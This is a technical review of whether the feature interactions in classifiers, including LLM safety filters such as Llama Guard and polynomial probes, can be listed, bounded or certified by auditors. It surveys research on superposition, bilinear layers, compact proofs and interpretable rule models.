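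The boxes also miss much of what they are meant to contain. When Kezins and colleagues built the single box for Llama from 9,900 exchanges, it contained only 23% of the 100 harmful exchanges they had held back. They attribute this to Llama's representations of harm being spread over a wide area. The number of dimensions may explain much of the shortfall. For any one activation, a new value has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. But if the 4,096 activations varied independently, a new exchange would be inside all the ranges only 44% of the time. With 768 activations, as in GPT-2 small, the figure would be 86%, close to the 83% they found for GPT-2.

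### What the coverage figures measure

The Gaussian results avoid the problem of extreme corners, but they are proofs about a fitted distribution rather than messages. A coverage of 90% means that 90% of that distribution lies above the threshold. The calculation is exact for the distribution, so any error comes from a mismatch between the distribution and real harmful text.

Coverage seems to match the test results poorly for two of the three classifiers. At the optimal threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test exchanges, far more than its coverage of 55% would suggest. Llama caught all 100, although its coverage is 80%. If 20% of harmful exchanges scored below Llama's threshold, the probability that a random sample of 100 would contain none of them is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. GPT-2 caught 85, which is consistent with its coverage of 90%.

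The fit for Llama ignores correlations between activations because there were too few exchanges to estimate them all, and Kezins and colleagues say that this may misstate the spread. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges score above the threshold would measure the same thing without assuming bell curves. BERT's coverage at the pessimistic threshold shows why the assumption matters. The calculated coverage is 100%, but at least one of the 10,000 exchanges scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13, so the classifier doesn't catch all harmful text.

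### The interactions are in the part left out

The head's score before the sigmoid is linear in the activations, so it has no interactions between them. Any conjunction of words that changes the classifier's decision must form earlier, in the transformer.

The same would be true of a transformer with one activation for each of the phishing filter's two rules and a linear head that added the two activations. An auditor could prove exact bounds for that head without learning which messages produce either activation, or that either one depends on a combination of features.

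Kezins and colleagues list this limitation and describe verifying the whole classifier as an open problem. To turn a proof about the head into one about text, an auditor would have to show that every message in some defined set produces activations inside the certified region. That requires defining the set and finding bounds that stay tight through every attention layer.

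## Can conjunctions be read from a network's weights and internal features?

An auditor with white-box access can look for conjunctions in the layers before the final score, either in the weights or in directions in activation space. A network can compute far more conjunctions than it has neurons, so they are harder to find than if each had its own neuron.

### How neurons can share ANDs

For two yes/no features, the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. For an AND of k features, the unit subtracts k − 1 from their sum instead. An auditor who found such a unit could read the conjunction from its weights.

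Giving every pair of 1,000 features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. A network can manage with fewer by using superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons, by directions that overlap slightly. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how to compute ANDs this way:

1. Let each neuron add up a random subset of the features and subtract 1. It then outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are present.
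2. To check whether features i and j are both present, average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

If i and j are the only features present, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only i is present, the average is 0. Errors come from other features that happen to share the same neurons.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 5%. About 25 neurons then read both features in any pair, i and j. If a message has i and two other features but not j, each of the other two raises the output of about 5% of those neurons by 1. The reading for "i and j" is therefore about 0.1 instead of 0. If readings above one half count as "yes", fewer than one in ten million will be wrong.

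But each message produces 499,500 readings, so one or two messages in a hundred will still have at least one wrong reading. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a more extreme example of a layer that fails on most inputs even though its expected share of errors is below 10^−21. An auditor should therefore count the messages that contain an error as well as the wrong readings.

The construction depends on sparsity. No message may have more than s features, and s must stay fixed as the total number of features, m, grows. With d neurons, Hänni and colleagues let each neuron read each feature with probability log²m/√d, which keeps the error to the order of

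s² · log²m / √d

Doubling the number of features in a message therefore quadruples this limit, and halving the limit takes four times as many neurons, if m stays the same.

The method extends to longer conjunctions, but it quickly becomes less accurate or needs far more neurons. For about 25 of 10,000 neurons to read any given set of ten features, each neuron would have to read 55% of all features. A message with nine of the ten and one unrelated feature would then wrongly give a reading of about 0.55. Keeping the probability of reading each feature at 5% would take about 256 trillion neurons. These requirements apply only if every ten-feature AND must be available at once. A network that needs just one of them can still compute it with a single neuron.

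### How many neurons are enough?

Hänni and colleagues say in their abstract that about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to compute all pairwise ANDs of m features. Their single-layer theorems require even fewer. The exponent 2/3 comes from their theorem about deep circuits, where extra layers clean up errors between steps.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a different kind of limit. It concerns a network architecture that can compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs, with the parameters determining the list. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares these results. In the table, ε is the largest permitted error, and the widths omit constant factors.

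| Task | Main conditions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Store N features without computing anything | fixed number present | log N |
| All pairs of m features, each with its own input | fixed number present | log⁸m / ε² |
| All pairs of m features, inputs in superposition | fixed number present | √m / ε², times logarithmic factors |
| A deep circuit of width m | at most s active in every layer, a negligible share of inputs may fail | m^(2/3)·s², times logarithmic factors |
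| Any ordered list of N ANDs, exactly | at most two present | √N · log N is enough |
| Any ordered list of N ANDs, some errors allowed | two present, fixed depth, few bits per parameter | at least √(N log N) |

The third and last rows are consistent because they concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same set of ANDs, and somebody who knows the weights chooses how to read each one. Adler and Shavit require the parameters to specify which AND appears in which place. All pairs of m features make about m²/2 ANDs, for which Adler and Shavit's lower bound is larger than m, while Hänni and colleagues need only about √m.

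Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound by counting. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, which can appear in 499,500! orders, and distinguishing these orders takes about 8.7 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that is about 1.1 million parameters, or one square matrix 1,045 neurons wide. They extend the argument to networks that are wrong on some inputs, as long as the error rate stays below one half.

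The logarithmic factors are large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula in the second row gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit, so it is a poor guide to the size of any existing network.

Adler and Shavit's result limits how many conjunctions a network can compute, since the number of ordered ANDs can't grow much faster than the number of parameters. But the limit is too high to keep a list of them manageable. By the same counting argument, Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, could specify about 5 billion ordered ANDs of a million features.

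The number of neurons is also weak evidence of how a network works. *The Ball and the Box* shows that if the encoding doesn't have to be a sum with one fixed direction per feature, 2k coordinates can carry every pairwise conjunction when at most k features are present, and one threshold unit can read each conjunction. For messages with at most three features, six coordinates are enough. An auditor who finds that a layer has far fewer neurons than features therefore can't infer which mechanism it uses.

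### A readable conjunction may do nothing

If an auditor trains a probe on the phishing filter's hidden layer and finds a direction that reveals whether a message both names a bank and has a link, the filter still may not use that combination. Hänni and colleagues prove that even an untrained layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, makes every pairwise AND readable.

In such a layer, each neuron gives each feature a random positive or negative weight. To read "i and j", the auditor adds the outputs of neurons that give both features the same sign, subtracts those of neurons that give them opposite signs, and rescales the result. If either feature is absent, the two groups have the same average output. If both are present, same-sign weights push a neuron's input further up or down. ReLU cuts off the downward pushes, so the same-sign group has the higher average output. The error shrinks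 roughly in proportion to 1/√d as the layer gets wider.

A complete list of the readable pairs could therefore contain every pair, in which case the auditor would learn nothing about the filter from it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Samuel Marks found in 2024 that probes could detect XORs of arbitrary concepts in language models. They also urge caution in judging how many sparse autoencoder features a model uses.

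To show that a conjunction matters, the auditor has to change it inside the network and see whether the decision changes. This is hard to do cleanly in superposition because the direction for one AND overlaps with the directions for others, and moving the activations along it can affect several conjunctions at once.

### What trained networks learn

Hänni and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all pairwise ANDs, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and exactly three features present. The networks learned to share neurons among the ANDs, but not in the way the theory describes.

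Each neuron in the trained networks gives every feature one of two weights, such as 0.1 and −0.25, whereas each neuron in the theoretical construction gives most features zero weight. For any pair of features, the trained neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows each group's output when the constant is 0.05 and no other features are present. The column headings give the weights on the first and second feature.

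| Features present | 0.1 and 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B) | −0.25 and 0.1 (C) | −0.25 and −0.25 (D) | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is an AND. Other combinations of the same four columns give XOR or any other rule on two features, so the rule the network computes depends on the weights applied to the hidden neurons' outputs, not on the neurons alone. An auditor who examined one neuron at a time would find no conjunction to list, because every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs.

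The networks kept this dense arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own. Newgas argues that averaging over more neurons reduces the error, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours spreading the computation across neurons. By the error argument, the dense circuit should have an advantage when the number of features present is small compared with √d/log²m. That value is only about 1.5 at the main settings, so the argument doesn't clearly apply when three features are present. Newgas says the analysis rests on approximations.

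With ten or more features present, training began to find worse solutions, especially in narrow networks. Some of these solutions just added the two inputs, giving about 0.4 for each feature present. Freezing the first layer at random values also led to similar readouts. Training that layer improved the loss only by a constant factor, so the random weights already provided much of what the task required.

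The loss function also affects whether neurons are shared. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions of one feature each. A network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. One trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, handled all 100 about equally well. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature then used five to seven neurons.

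Adler and Shavit's own method sends the two inputs of each AND to a shared set of neurons that serves as a channel for that output. They report that later work with Dan Alistarh found this arrangement in small trained networks. There is fairly good evidence that training can produce shared ANDs in toy models, but all of these networks learned tasks that researchers had designed to encourage sharing, and none was a working text filter.

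### Bilinear layers

Some networks make their interactions explicit in the weights. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no ReLU or similar operation. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes it as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where W and V are tables of weights and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. In output k, the coefficient of the pair xi·xj is

Wki·Vkj + Wkj·Vki

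An auditor can calculate every coefficient from the weights, without running the network on any data. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, each output has 499,500 coefficients for pairs and 1,000 for squares. This list is complete for one layer, so it includes interactions that never occur in the auditor's test data.

To shorten the list, the auditor can arrange an output's coefficients in a symmetric matrix and split it into eigenvectors, each of which contributes a weighted square. For example, the conjunction x1·x2 becomes

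¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

One AND thus appears as two patterns with opposite signs, so the patterns are not a list of rules. Pearce and colleagues, in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), found that a few eigenvectors approximate many sparse autoencoder features in language models well, particularly when they are strongly active. They expect the patterns to be harder to interpret when an output needs many of them.

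They also suggest that an auditor could bound a layer's output by measuring the weights that a simplified account leaves out. If the auditor keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, and every discarded eigenvalue is at most ρ in absolute value, the discarded part can change the output by at most ρ times the squared length of the input. For yes/no inputs with at most 20 features present, that limit is 20ρ, or 0.2 when ρ is 0.01. The bound covers the combined effect of all the discarded interactions, including those nobody has examined.

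Both the list and the bound apply to a single layer. The phishing filter's exception for known senders needs the product x3·x4·x5, which requires a second bilinear layer. Two layers can produce products of up to four inputs, and 1,000 inputs have about 42 billion such products. Each further layer doubles the maximum number of inputs in a product. In a transformer, softmax attention also comes between the layers, and softmax isn't a polynomial.

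Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers can replace the usual ones in transformers with little downside. Like polynomial probes, bilinear layers help a developer building a new filter, but they don't help an auditor who receives one with ordinary layers. A bilinear layer's inputs are also activations, so an auditor with a complete list of their products would still have to translate it into combinations of words.

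### Interactions among sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides directions that are often easier to interpret than single activations, and an auditor can look for interactions among those. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) uses sparse autoencoder features with a factorization machine to study why language models refuse requests. A factorization machine is a model with a weight for each feature and a short list of numbers, vi, for each feature. Its score is

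b + Σ wi·xi + Σ (vi · vj)·xi·xj

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The strength of an interaction between two features is the sum of the products of their lists. For 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, but if each list has eight numbers, the model needs only 80,000 numbers to describe all the pairs.

This saving limits which interactions the model can represent. For example, a filter with 20 non-overlapping pairs needs at least 20 numbers per list, because if we choose one feature from each pair, the product of any two chosen features' lists must be zero. With only eight numbers per list, the factorization machine must leave out some of the filter's interactions or include ones the filter doesn't have.

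A factorization machine misrepresents longer conjunctions in a different way. It can show an AND of three features only as interactions between pairs, as the Shapley indices limited to pairs do, even though no pair has any effect on its own. Because the weights are fitted to examples, they also do not reflect combinations that never appear in those examples.

The list of features is incomplete too. Adler and Shavit note that Anthropic's researchers identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude larger. Even twelve million features form 72 trillion pairs, which would take about 2,300 years to test at a thousand pairs a second.

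Sparse autoencoders can also split one feature into several, as Shi and colleagues report, so one conjunction could appear as many weaker ones. An autoencoder might also learn a whole conjunction as a single feature, and then the factorization machine would have no interaction to detect. An auditor can treat the interactions it does detect as hypotheses to test in the network, but not as a complete list.

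### Proofs built from explanations

A partial explanation can support a proof about every input if the auditor allows for what the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests this on small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. The networks have one attention layer and no ReLU layers.

An auditor could prove such a network's accuracy by running it on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, for example, this takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. If the auditor thinks that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most, the proof can instead compare attention scores for the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers. But it must then also allow for the worst effect of everything this explanation omits.

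A shorter proof needs less calculation but usually gives a lower guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. If the verifier is sound, a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so tightness is a useful test of an explanation.

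Their main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. After the auditor has explained the main mechanism, many small effects with no obvious pattern remain. If there are 1,000 such effects, each of size 0.01 and with a random sign, their sum is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. A proof that treats them separately has to allow for 10, because it can't rule out that they all have the same sign.

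The result bounds the model's accuracy but doesn't list its conjunctions. Accuracy, like R², is an average, so a model with a guaranteed accuracy of 99.9% could still have a rare trigger. To rule out such a trigger, the auditor would need a proof about the worst input. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, and they leave larger models with additional kinds of layers to future work.

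### Certifying what an attention head does

Researchers often describe an attention head by what it does on a few sentences. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove that such a description holds throughout a small region around an input. They certify three properties:

- whether the same tokens keep the highest attention weights
- whether a chosen group of tokens keeps at least a certain share of the attention
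- how concentrated the attention can be

The proofs use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can't exceed 0.3, so the first token always receives the most attention. Without the constraint on the sum, the ranges would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

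Zhang and colleagues tested two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had labelled duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the same word. On 60 ordinary prompts, the first head showed this pattern every time and the second did so 36 times. When every embedding coordinate could move by up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify the first head's main target on all 60 prompts but the second's on only one. They could not certify either head's main target when the limit was raised to 0.002.

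Zhang and colleagues estimate that a movement of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate at that scale doesn't cover replacing even one word. In BERT-tiny, a small language model, they also certified regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. This is closer to what a text auditor needs, but they could certify at most 57% of cases for either head's main target.

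The guarantee is also weaker beyond the first layer, where the method approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and has to bound the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues have an analytical bound, but in practice they use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Their searches found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can still miss the worst case.

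Even a fully proven certificate would cover only where a head attends. In the phishing filter, a head could provably attend to "password" in every permitted variant of a message while a later neuron combined the password request with the bank's name. The certificate would be correct but would not include the conjunction that blocks the message.

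## Can a classifier be built so that its interactions can be listed?

An auditor who receives a finished network has to work out which interactions it contains. A developer can spare the auditor this work by training a model whose form allows only certain interactions, so the complete list can be read from the model. On tabular data, such models are often about as accurate as unrestricted ones. Text is harder because the model needs features as input, and those usually come from a language model.

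### Additive models with selected pairs

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. In 2013, Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues extended this to GA2M, which also includes some pairs:

s(x) = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The second sum covers only the selected pairs. Each fi is a curve that an auditor can plot, and each fij is a table with one feature along each axis. Explainable Boosting Machines, a widely used version from Microsoft, build the curves and tables from many small decision trees.

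There are usually too many pairs to include them all, so the developer needs a quick way to choose among them. Lou and colleagues' method, called FAST, works as follows:

1. Fit the single-feature curves and record the error that remains on each training example.
2. For each pair, cut the range of each feature in two. This sorts the examples into four groups.
3. Predict the average remaining error in each group, and look for the cuts that make these predictions most accurate.
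4. Rank the pairs by how much of the error they explain, and add the best ones to the model.

A pair that occurs in one message in 100,000 explains almost none of the error, so FAST will probably leave it out. The auditor's list is still complete, because the model then has no interaction between those two features. The cost is that the filter may miss an attack that depends on the pair. (When features are correlated, the same model can also have several different sets of curves and tables.)

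A complete list of interaction terms is still not a list of triggers. The phishing filter, for example, needs only one pair. It blocks a message exactly when

3·x1x2 + x3 + x4 − x5 > 1.5

An auditor who read only the interaction terms would find the bank and password rule but miss the link and deadline rule, which comes from single-feature contributions adding up. To find every trigger, the auditor has to check which sets of features keep the score above 1.5 whatever the other features are. That means calculating the lowest possible score for each set, which can be hard when there are many pairs.

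### Why a list of pairs doesn't give a bound

A pairwise model on 50 yes/no features has at most 1,225 interaction terms, which an auditor could read in an afternoon. But finding the highest score of such a model is NP-hard in general, because it includes max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups.

To turn max-cut into a pairwise score, give each point a yes/no feature that records its group. For each line between points i and j, add

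xi + xj − 2·xi·xj

This equals 1 if the two points are in different groups and 0 otherwise. The score therefore counts the lines between the groups, and maximising it solves the max-cut problem. A method that could quickly maximise every pairwise score would also solve every max-cut problem quickly.

An auditor can always get a valid upper limit by adding up the highest value of each term, but the limit may be loose. If all 50 points are connected to one another, each of the 1,225 terms can reach 1 on its own, so this limit is 1,225. The terms can't all reach 1 together, though, and the true maximum is 625, with 25 points in each group.

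Symmetry makes that example easy to solve. For an irregular network, trying all 2^50 inputs at a thousand a second would take about 36,000 years. A good solver would probably need far less time for 50 features, because it can rule out most inputs without trying them. But no known method stays fast on every model as the number of features grows.

Some pairwise models are easy to bound. If all the pair weights on yes/no features are positive, standard network-flow algorithms find the highest score efficiently, although the lowest score can still be hard to find. Both are easy if the interacting pairs form a tree, meaning that following them from feature to feature never leads back to the start. Take the score

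3·x1x2 − 2·x2x3 + x3

Here x1 and x3 each interact only with x2, so the auditor can choose the best values of x1 and x3 separately for each value of x2. If x2 = 1, the best choices are x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, for a score of 3. If x2 = 0, the best choice is x3 = 1, for a score of 1. The maximum score is therefore 3.

In a larger tree, the auditor starts with the features at the ends of the branches and works inwards. A tree of 50 features has 49 connected pairs with four combinations each, so about 200 small calculations are enough. The method also works when the network of pairs is only roughly tree-like, but the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor has to consider together. A developer who wants exact bounds could allow only pairs that keep the network close to a tree, though this would probably make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

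### Which models allow an exact worst case

*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) compares model types by how easily an auditor can find their worst behaviour. It measures this behaviour by maximum deviation, the largest difference between the outputs of a model and a trusted reference model over a chosen set of inputs. The reference might be an established credit score or a small decision tree that experts have checked. If the reference is a constant, the maximum deviation occurs at the model's highest or lowest score.

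| Model under audit | Finding the maximum deviation from a reference tree |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Exact: compare each pair of overlapping leaves |
| Linear or additive model without pairs | Exact: find the highest and lowest score within each leaf of the reference |
| Many trees added together | Search, with upper and lower limits whenever it stops |
| Black box | Queries only, with much weaker guarantees |

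If two trees have 100 leaves each, the auditor makes at most 10,000 comparisons. For an additive model and a reference tree with 20 leaves, 40 calculations are enough, and each one treats the features separately. The additive models in the study have no pair terms. If they did, the auditor could no longer treat the features separately and would face the max-cut problem again.

For an ensemble, the search picks one leaf from each tree so that some input could reach all of them. At each stage, it computes an upper limit on the deviation by using the most extreme compatible leaf in every tree it hasn't yet considered. If that limit is no higher than the largest deviation found so far, the search drops that branch.

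The same search can handle a list of weighted conjunctions. A rule such as "if A, B and C are all present, add 2 to the score" is equivalent to a small tree with four leaves, so the list becomes an ensemble with one tree per rule. The auditor starts with a complete list of interactions but still has to search for the worst combination of rules.

Wei and colleagues applied the search to random forests trained on Adult Income. The upper limit was tight enough to show that the maximum deviation fell as trees were added. They suggest that averaging more trees may make the model smoother. A larger model can therefore deviate less in the worst case, even though it is harder to interpret.

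A bound on a readable approximation of a black-box filter doesn't bound the filter itself unless the auditor also knows the largest gap between the two models. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on that gap. A developer can avoid the problem by using the readable model as the filter.

### Classifiers written as short rules

A developer can also train the classifier directly as a DNF, an OR of conjunctions. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel call such a classifier interpretable if, for any input, at most k features are enough to guarantee the decision, whether it is a block or a pass. They prove that a classifier meets this definition exactly when both the blocked inputs and the passing inputs can be described by rules with at most k conditions each.

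The lists are then also limited in length, because each decision needs at most k^k rules, however many features the classifier has. The limit is 27 rules for k = 3, 256 for k = 4 and 46,656 for k = 6. The phishing filter meets the standard with k = 3, since two rules describe its blocked messages and six describe the rest.

Decision trees with at most k questions on any path meet this standard. Cooper and colleagues propose the nested k-DNF as an alternative. The developer arranges conditions in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each rule may take any number of conditions from each row, starting from the left, up to k in total.

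This arrangement keeps explanations short for messages that pass. Such an explanation must contradict at least one condition in every blocking rule. If it contradicts two conditions in the same row, the one further right is unnecessary, because any rule that contains it also contains the one further left. An explanation therefore needs at most one condition per row, and at most k in total.

The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" can be written as a nested 2-DNF, while a decision tree for it needs paths of four questions. But neither form was consistently better on 11 standard datasets. For k = 3, the best nested formula reached 87% on Lymph, a medical dataset, and a decision tree reached 80%. For k = 6, the tree reached 92% on Tic-tac-toe and the best nested formula reached 79%.

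The Tic-tac-toe result is surprising because the task, telling whether X has won, needs only eight rules of three squares each. Either the nested form can't express those rules at k = 6, or the training method, which Cooper and colleagues describe as a simple heuristic, didn't find them. So training a readable model may not produce a short, accurate list even when one exists.

Cooper and colleagues compare their formulas only with decision trees of limited depth. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) compare short DNFs with random forests and XGBoost in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*. They turn each numerical feature into a yes/no feature by splitting it at its median, then select at most ten features. For each combination of the selected features' values, the formula predicts the class that combination most often has in the training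 data. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Dataset | Features used, on average | Short formula | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 3.8 | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Heart Disease | 3.9 | 81.2% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Hepatitis | 2.7 | 80.7% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Colon | 2.1 | 80.6% | 83.9% | 72.6% |

The last two datasets have only 155 and 63 examples, so small differences in those rows mean little. The loss was larger on RoadSafety, which has 111,762 examples. A formula with three rules scored 73.2%, while unrestricted models averaged 83.2%.

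One formula predicts heart disease when at least two of three conditions hold. Several averaged measures of interaction are zero for every pair of conditions in this kind of rule, but an auditor who reads the formula sees the pairs immediately.

The formulas also show what the classifier predicts by default. Jaakkola and colleagues include a combination in the formula only if it occurs in the training data, so any combination that never occurred gets a negative prediction. A safety filter that predicts harm would therefore pass every combination of the selected features that is missing from the training data. An auditor who has the whole formula can find these combinations and ask the developer to block them.

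### Polynomials in a language model's activations

These results all concern tables with named columns. For text, developers often use a language model's activations as the features. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trains filters called truncated polynomial classifiers on activations averaged over all the tokens in a prompt. The score starts with a linear probe and adds products of two activations, then of three, and so on up to five.

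The classifier is trained one order of interaction at a time, and the earlier terms are frozen before the next are added. A developer can therefore stop at any order and still have a working filter. An auditor who can only analyze pairwise interactions could ask the developer to deploy the filter without the higher-order terms.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the filters on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many attempts to evade filters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The MLP is a small neural network about the same size as the polynomial.

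| Language model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Polynomial, up to order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial matches the unrestricted network, so limiting the form of the interactions doesn't hurt performance here. But it beats the linear probe by at most 1.4 points. Interactions helped more when Oldfield and colleagues tested the Gemma filters on ToxicChat, a dataset not used in training, where they raised F1 from 46 to 58.

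The polynomial also did better than Llama-Guard-3-8B, which scored 77 on WildGuardMix. That comparison is less fair, because Llama Guard wasn't trained specifically on this dataset.

To save computation, the filter can stop early if the lower-order terms give a confident answer. This complicates the audit, because the filter never computes the higher-order terms for a prompt that the linear probe confidently passes. An auditor would have to bound the score at every order where the filter might stop.

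### When the complete list is too long to read

A layer with 4,096 activations has 8,386,560 pairs. An auditor who spent one second on each would need 97 days without a break. The layer also has about 11 billion sets of three activations and nearly 10^16 sets of five.

Oldfield and colleagues avoid storing a separate weight for each set by using a low-rank form. The pair terms, including squares, become

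Σ λr · (z · ur)², summed over r = 1 to 64

where z is the list of activations. Each ur is a list of 4,096 weights, so z · ur is a weighted sum of all the activations. For 4,096 activations, this takes 262,208 numbers in place of 8.4 million pair weights, and each higher order takes the same amount.

The low-rank form makes the filter cheap to store and run. It also gives the auditor 64 patterns to interpret instead of millions of pairs. But each pattern can involve every activation, and the pairs haven't gone away. The weight of any pair zi·zj is

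2 · Σ λr · uir · ujr

which is usually not zero. The auditor can calculate any entry in the list on demand, but the list is no shorter.

A single entry may explain very little of a score. For example, Oldfield and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb. The filter, stopped after the pair terms, gave the request a score of 18.11, which marks it as clearly harmful. Two of the pairs that contributed most added 0.005 each, less than 0.03% of the total. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and not obviously legible to humans.

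Whether the pair terms can be bounded depends on which activations the auditor considers. If the auditor limits the length of the activation vector, standard methods efficiently find the exact worst case of a quadratic score. If each activation has its own range, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, for the same reason as max-cut.

### The inputs already contain interactions

Even if the list were short, a more basic objection is that the activations may already depend on combinations of words, as with the toxicity classifiers' linear heads.

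An auditor can infer very little about the number of words in a trigger from the number of activations in a term. If the phishing filter's two rules each had their own activation, the product of those activations would be a single pair on the auditor's list but would involve five features of the message. If two activations both track the bank's name, their product is also listed as a pair, but it involves only one feature.

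A linear probe, which has no interactions, detects harmful requests nearly as well as a polynomial probe with products of five activations. Whether a request is harmful surely depends on how its words combine, so the language model has probably done most of the combining already, in layers that a list of the probe's interactions doesn't cover.

One approach is to build the classifier from learned features that have names. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoder features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. It reduces each feature to yes/no questions, such as whether the feature is active anywhere in the text, and combines a few answers with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. The main version uses at most five of these operations and an average of 3.8 features.

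Four yes/no features have only 16 combinations, so an auditor can list every conjunction in a 16-row table and get an exact bound, which is impossible for a large network. The filters averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 classification tasks, compared with 81.7% for a probe on about 16,000 autoencoder features and 83.8% for the best probe on raw activations.

This comparison favours the small filters, which could draw on every layer and token, while the other probes used only the last token at one layer. When the filters had the same access as the other probes, their accuracy fell to 74.0%. The results also depended on the task. The small filters beat the autoencoder probe by 2.6 points on tasks where the presence of certain concepts decides the answer, such as spotting spam, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on relations between sentences or concepts.

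The small number of features, not the simple logic, limited accuracy. When Spanioli and David trained boosted trees, neural networks and other classifiers on the same few features, accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 80.6%. On one task, detecting sadness in tweets, 95% of examples had the same values on all eight features as an example with the opposite label. With 128 features, this fell to 0.2%, but a table of every combination would then have 2^128 rows.

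Spanioli and David choose features one at a time, by how differently they occur in the two classes. They note that this may miss useful combinations. A feature that matters only in an XOR, for example, would look useless by this measure. A machine also writes the feature descriptions, and some are vague or wrong. Even a correct description doesn't define exactly which texts activate a feature, so the 16-row table is not a proof about messages.

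### Finding errors without a complete account

Defenders of readable models can reply that an auditor doesn't need to understand everything to find a mistake. In the best-known case, Caruana and colleagues (2015) used GA2M to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals treated these patients more intensively, but using it to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. Doctors could see the error in a single term and correct that term.

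Wei and colleagues found a similar oddity without inspecting every curve. They compared an Explainable Boosting Machine with a decision tree on Adult Income and looked at the inputs where the two differed most. This led them to capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759, where the boosting machine's curve dropped sharply. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the drop may be an artefact.

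In a mortgage example, the largest positive differences were for applicants whose debts were too high for the reference tree to favour approval. The new model gave them a much better chance, partly because they had requested preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree's prediction. They also stress that a large deviation can be good, since the new model may capture something the reference misses.

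These are good reasons to prefer readable models for tables of data, but weaker reasons to prefer them for text filters. Asthma and capital losses are features that people already understand, and both errors appeared in the curve of a single feature, not in a conjunction. Spanioli and David say that their rules can reveal shortcuts in a dataset, but they haven't tested whether people understand the rules more reliably than they understand a short list of a linear probe's largest weights.

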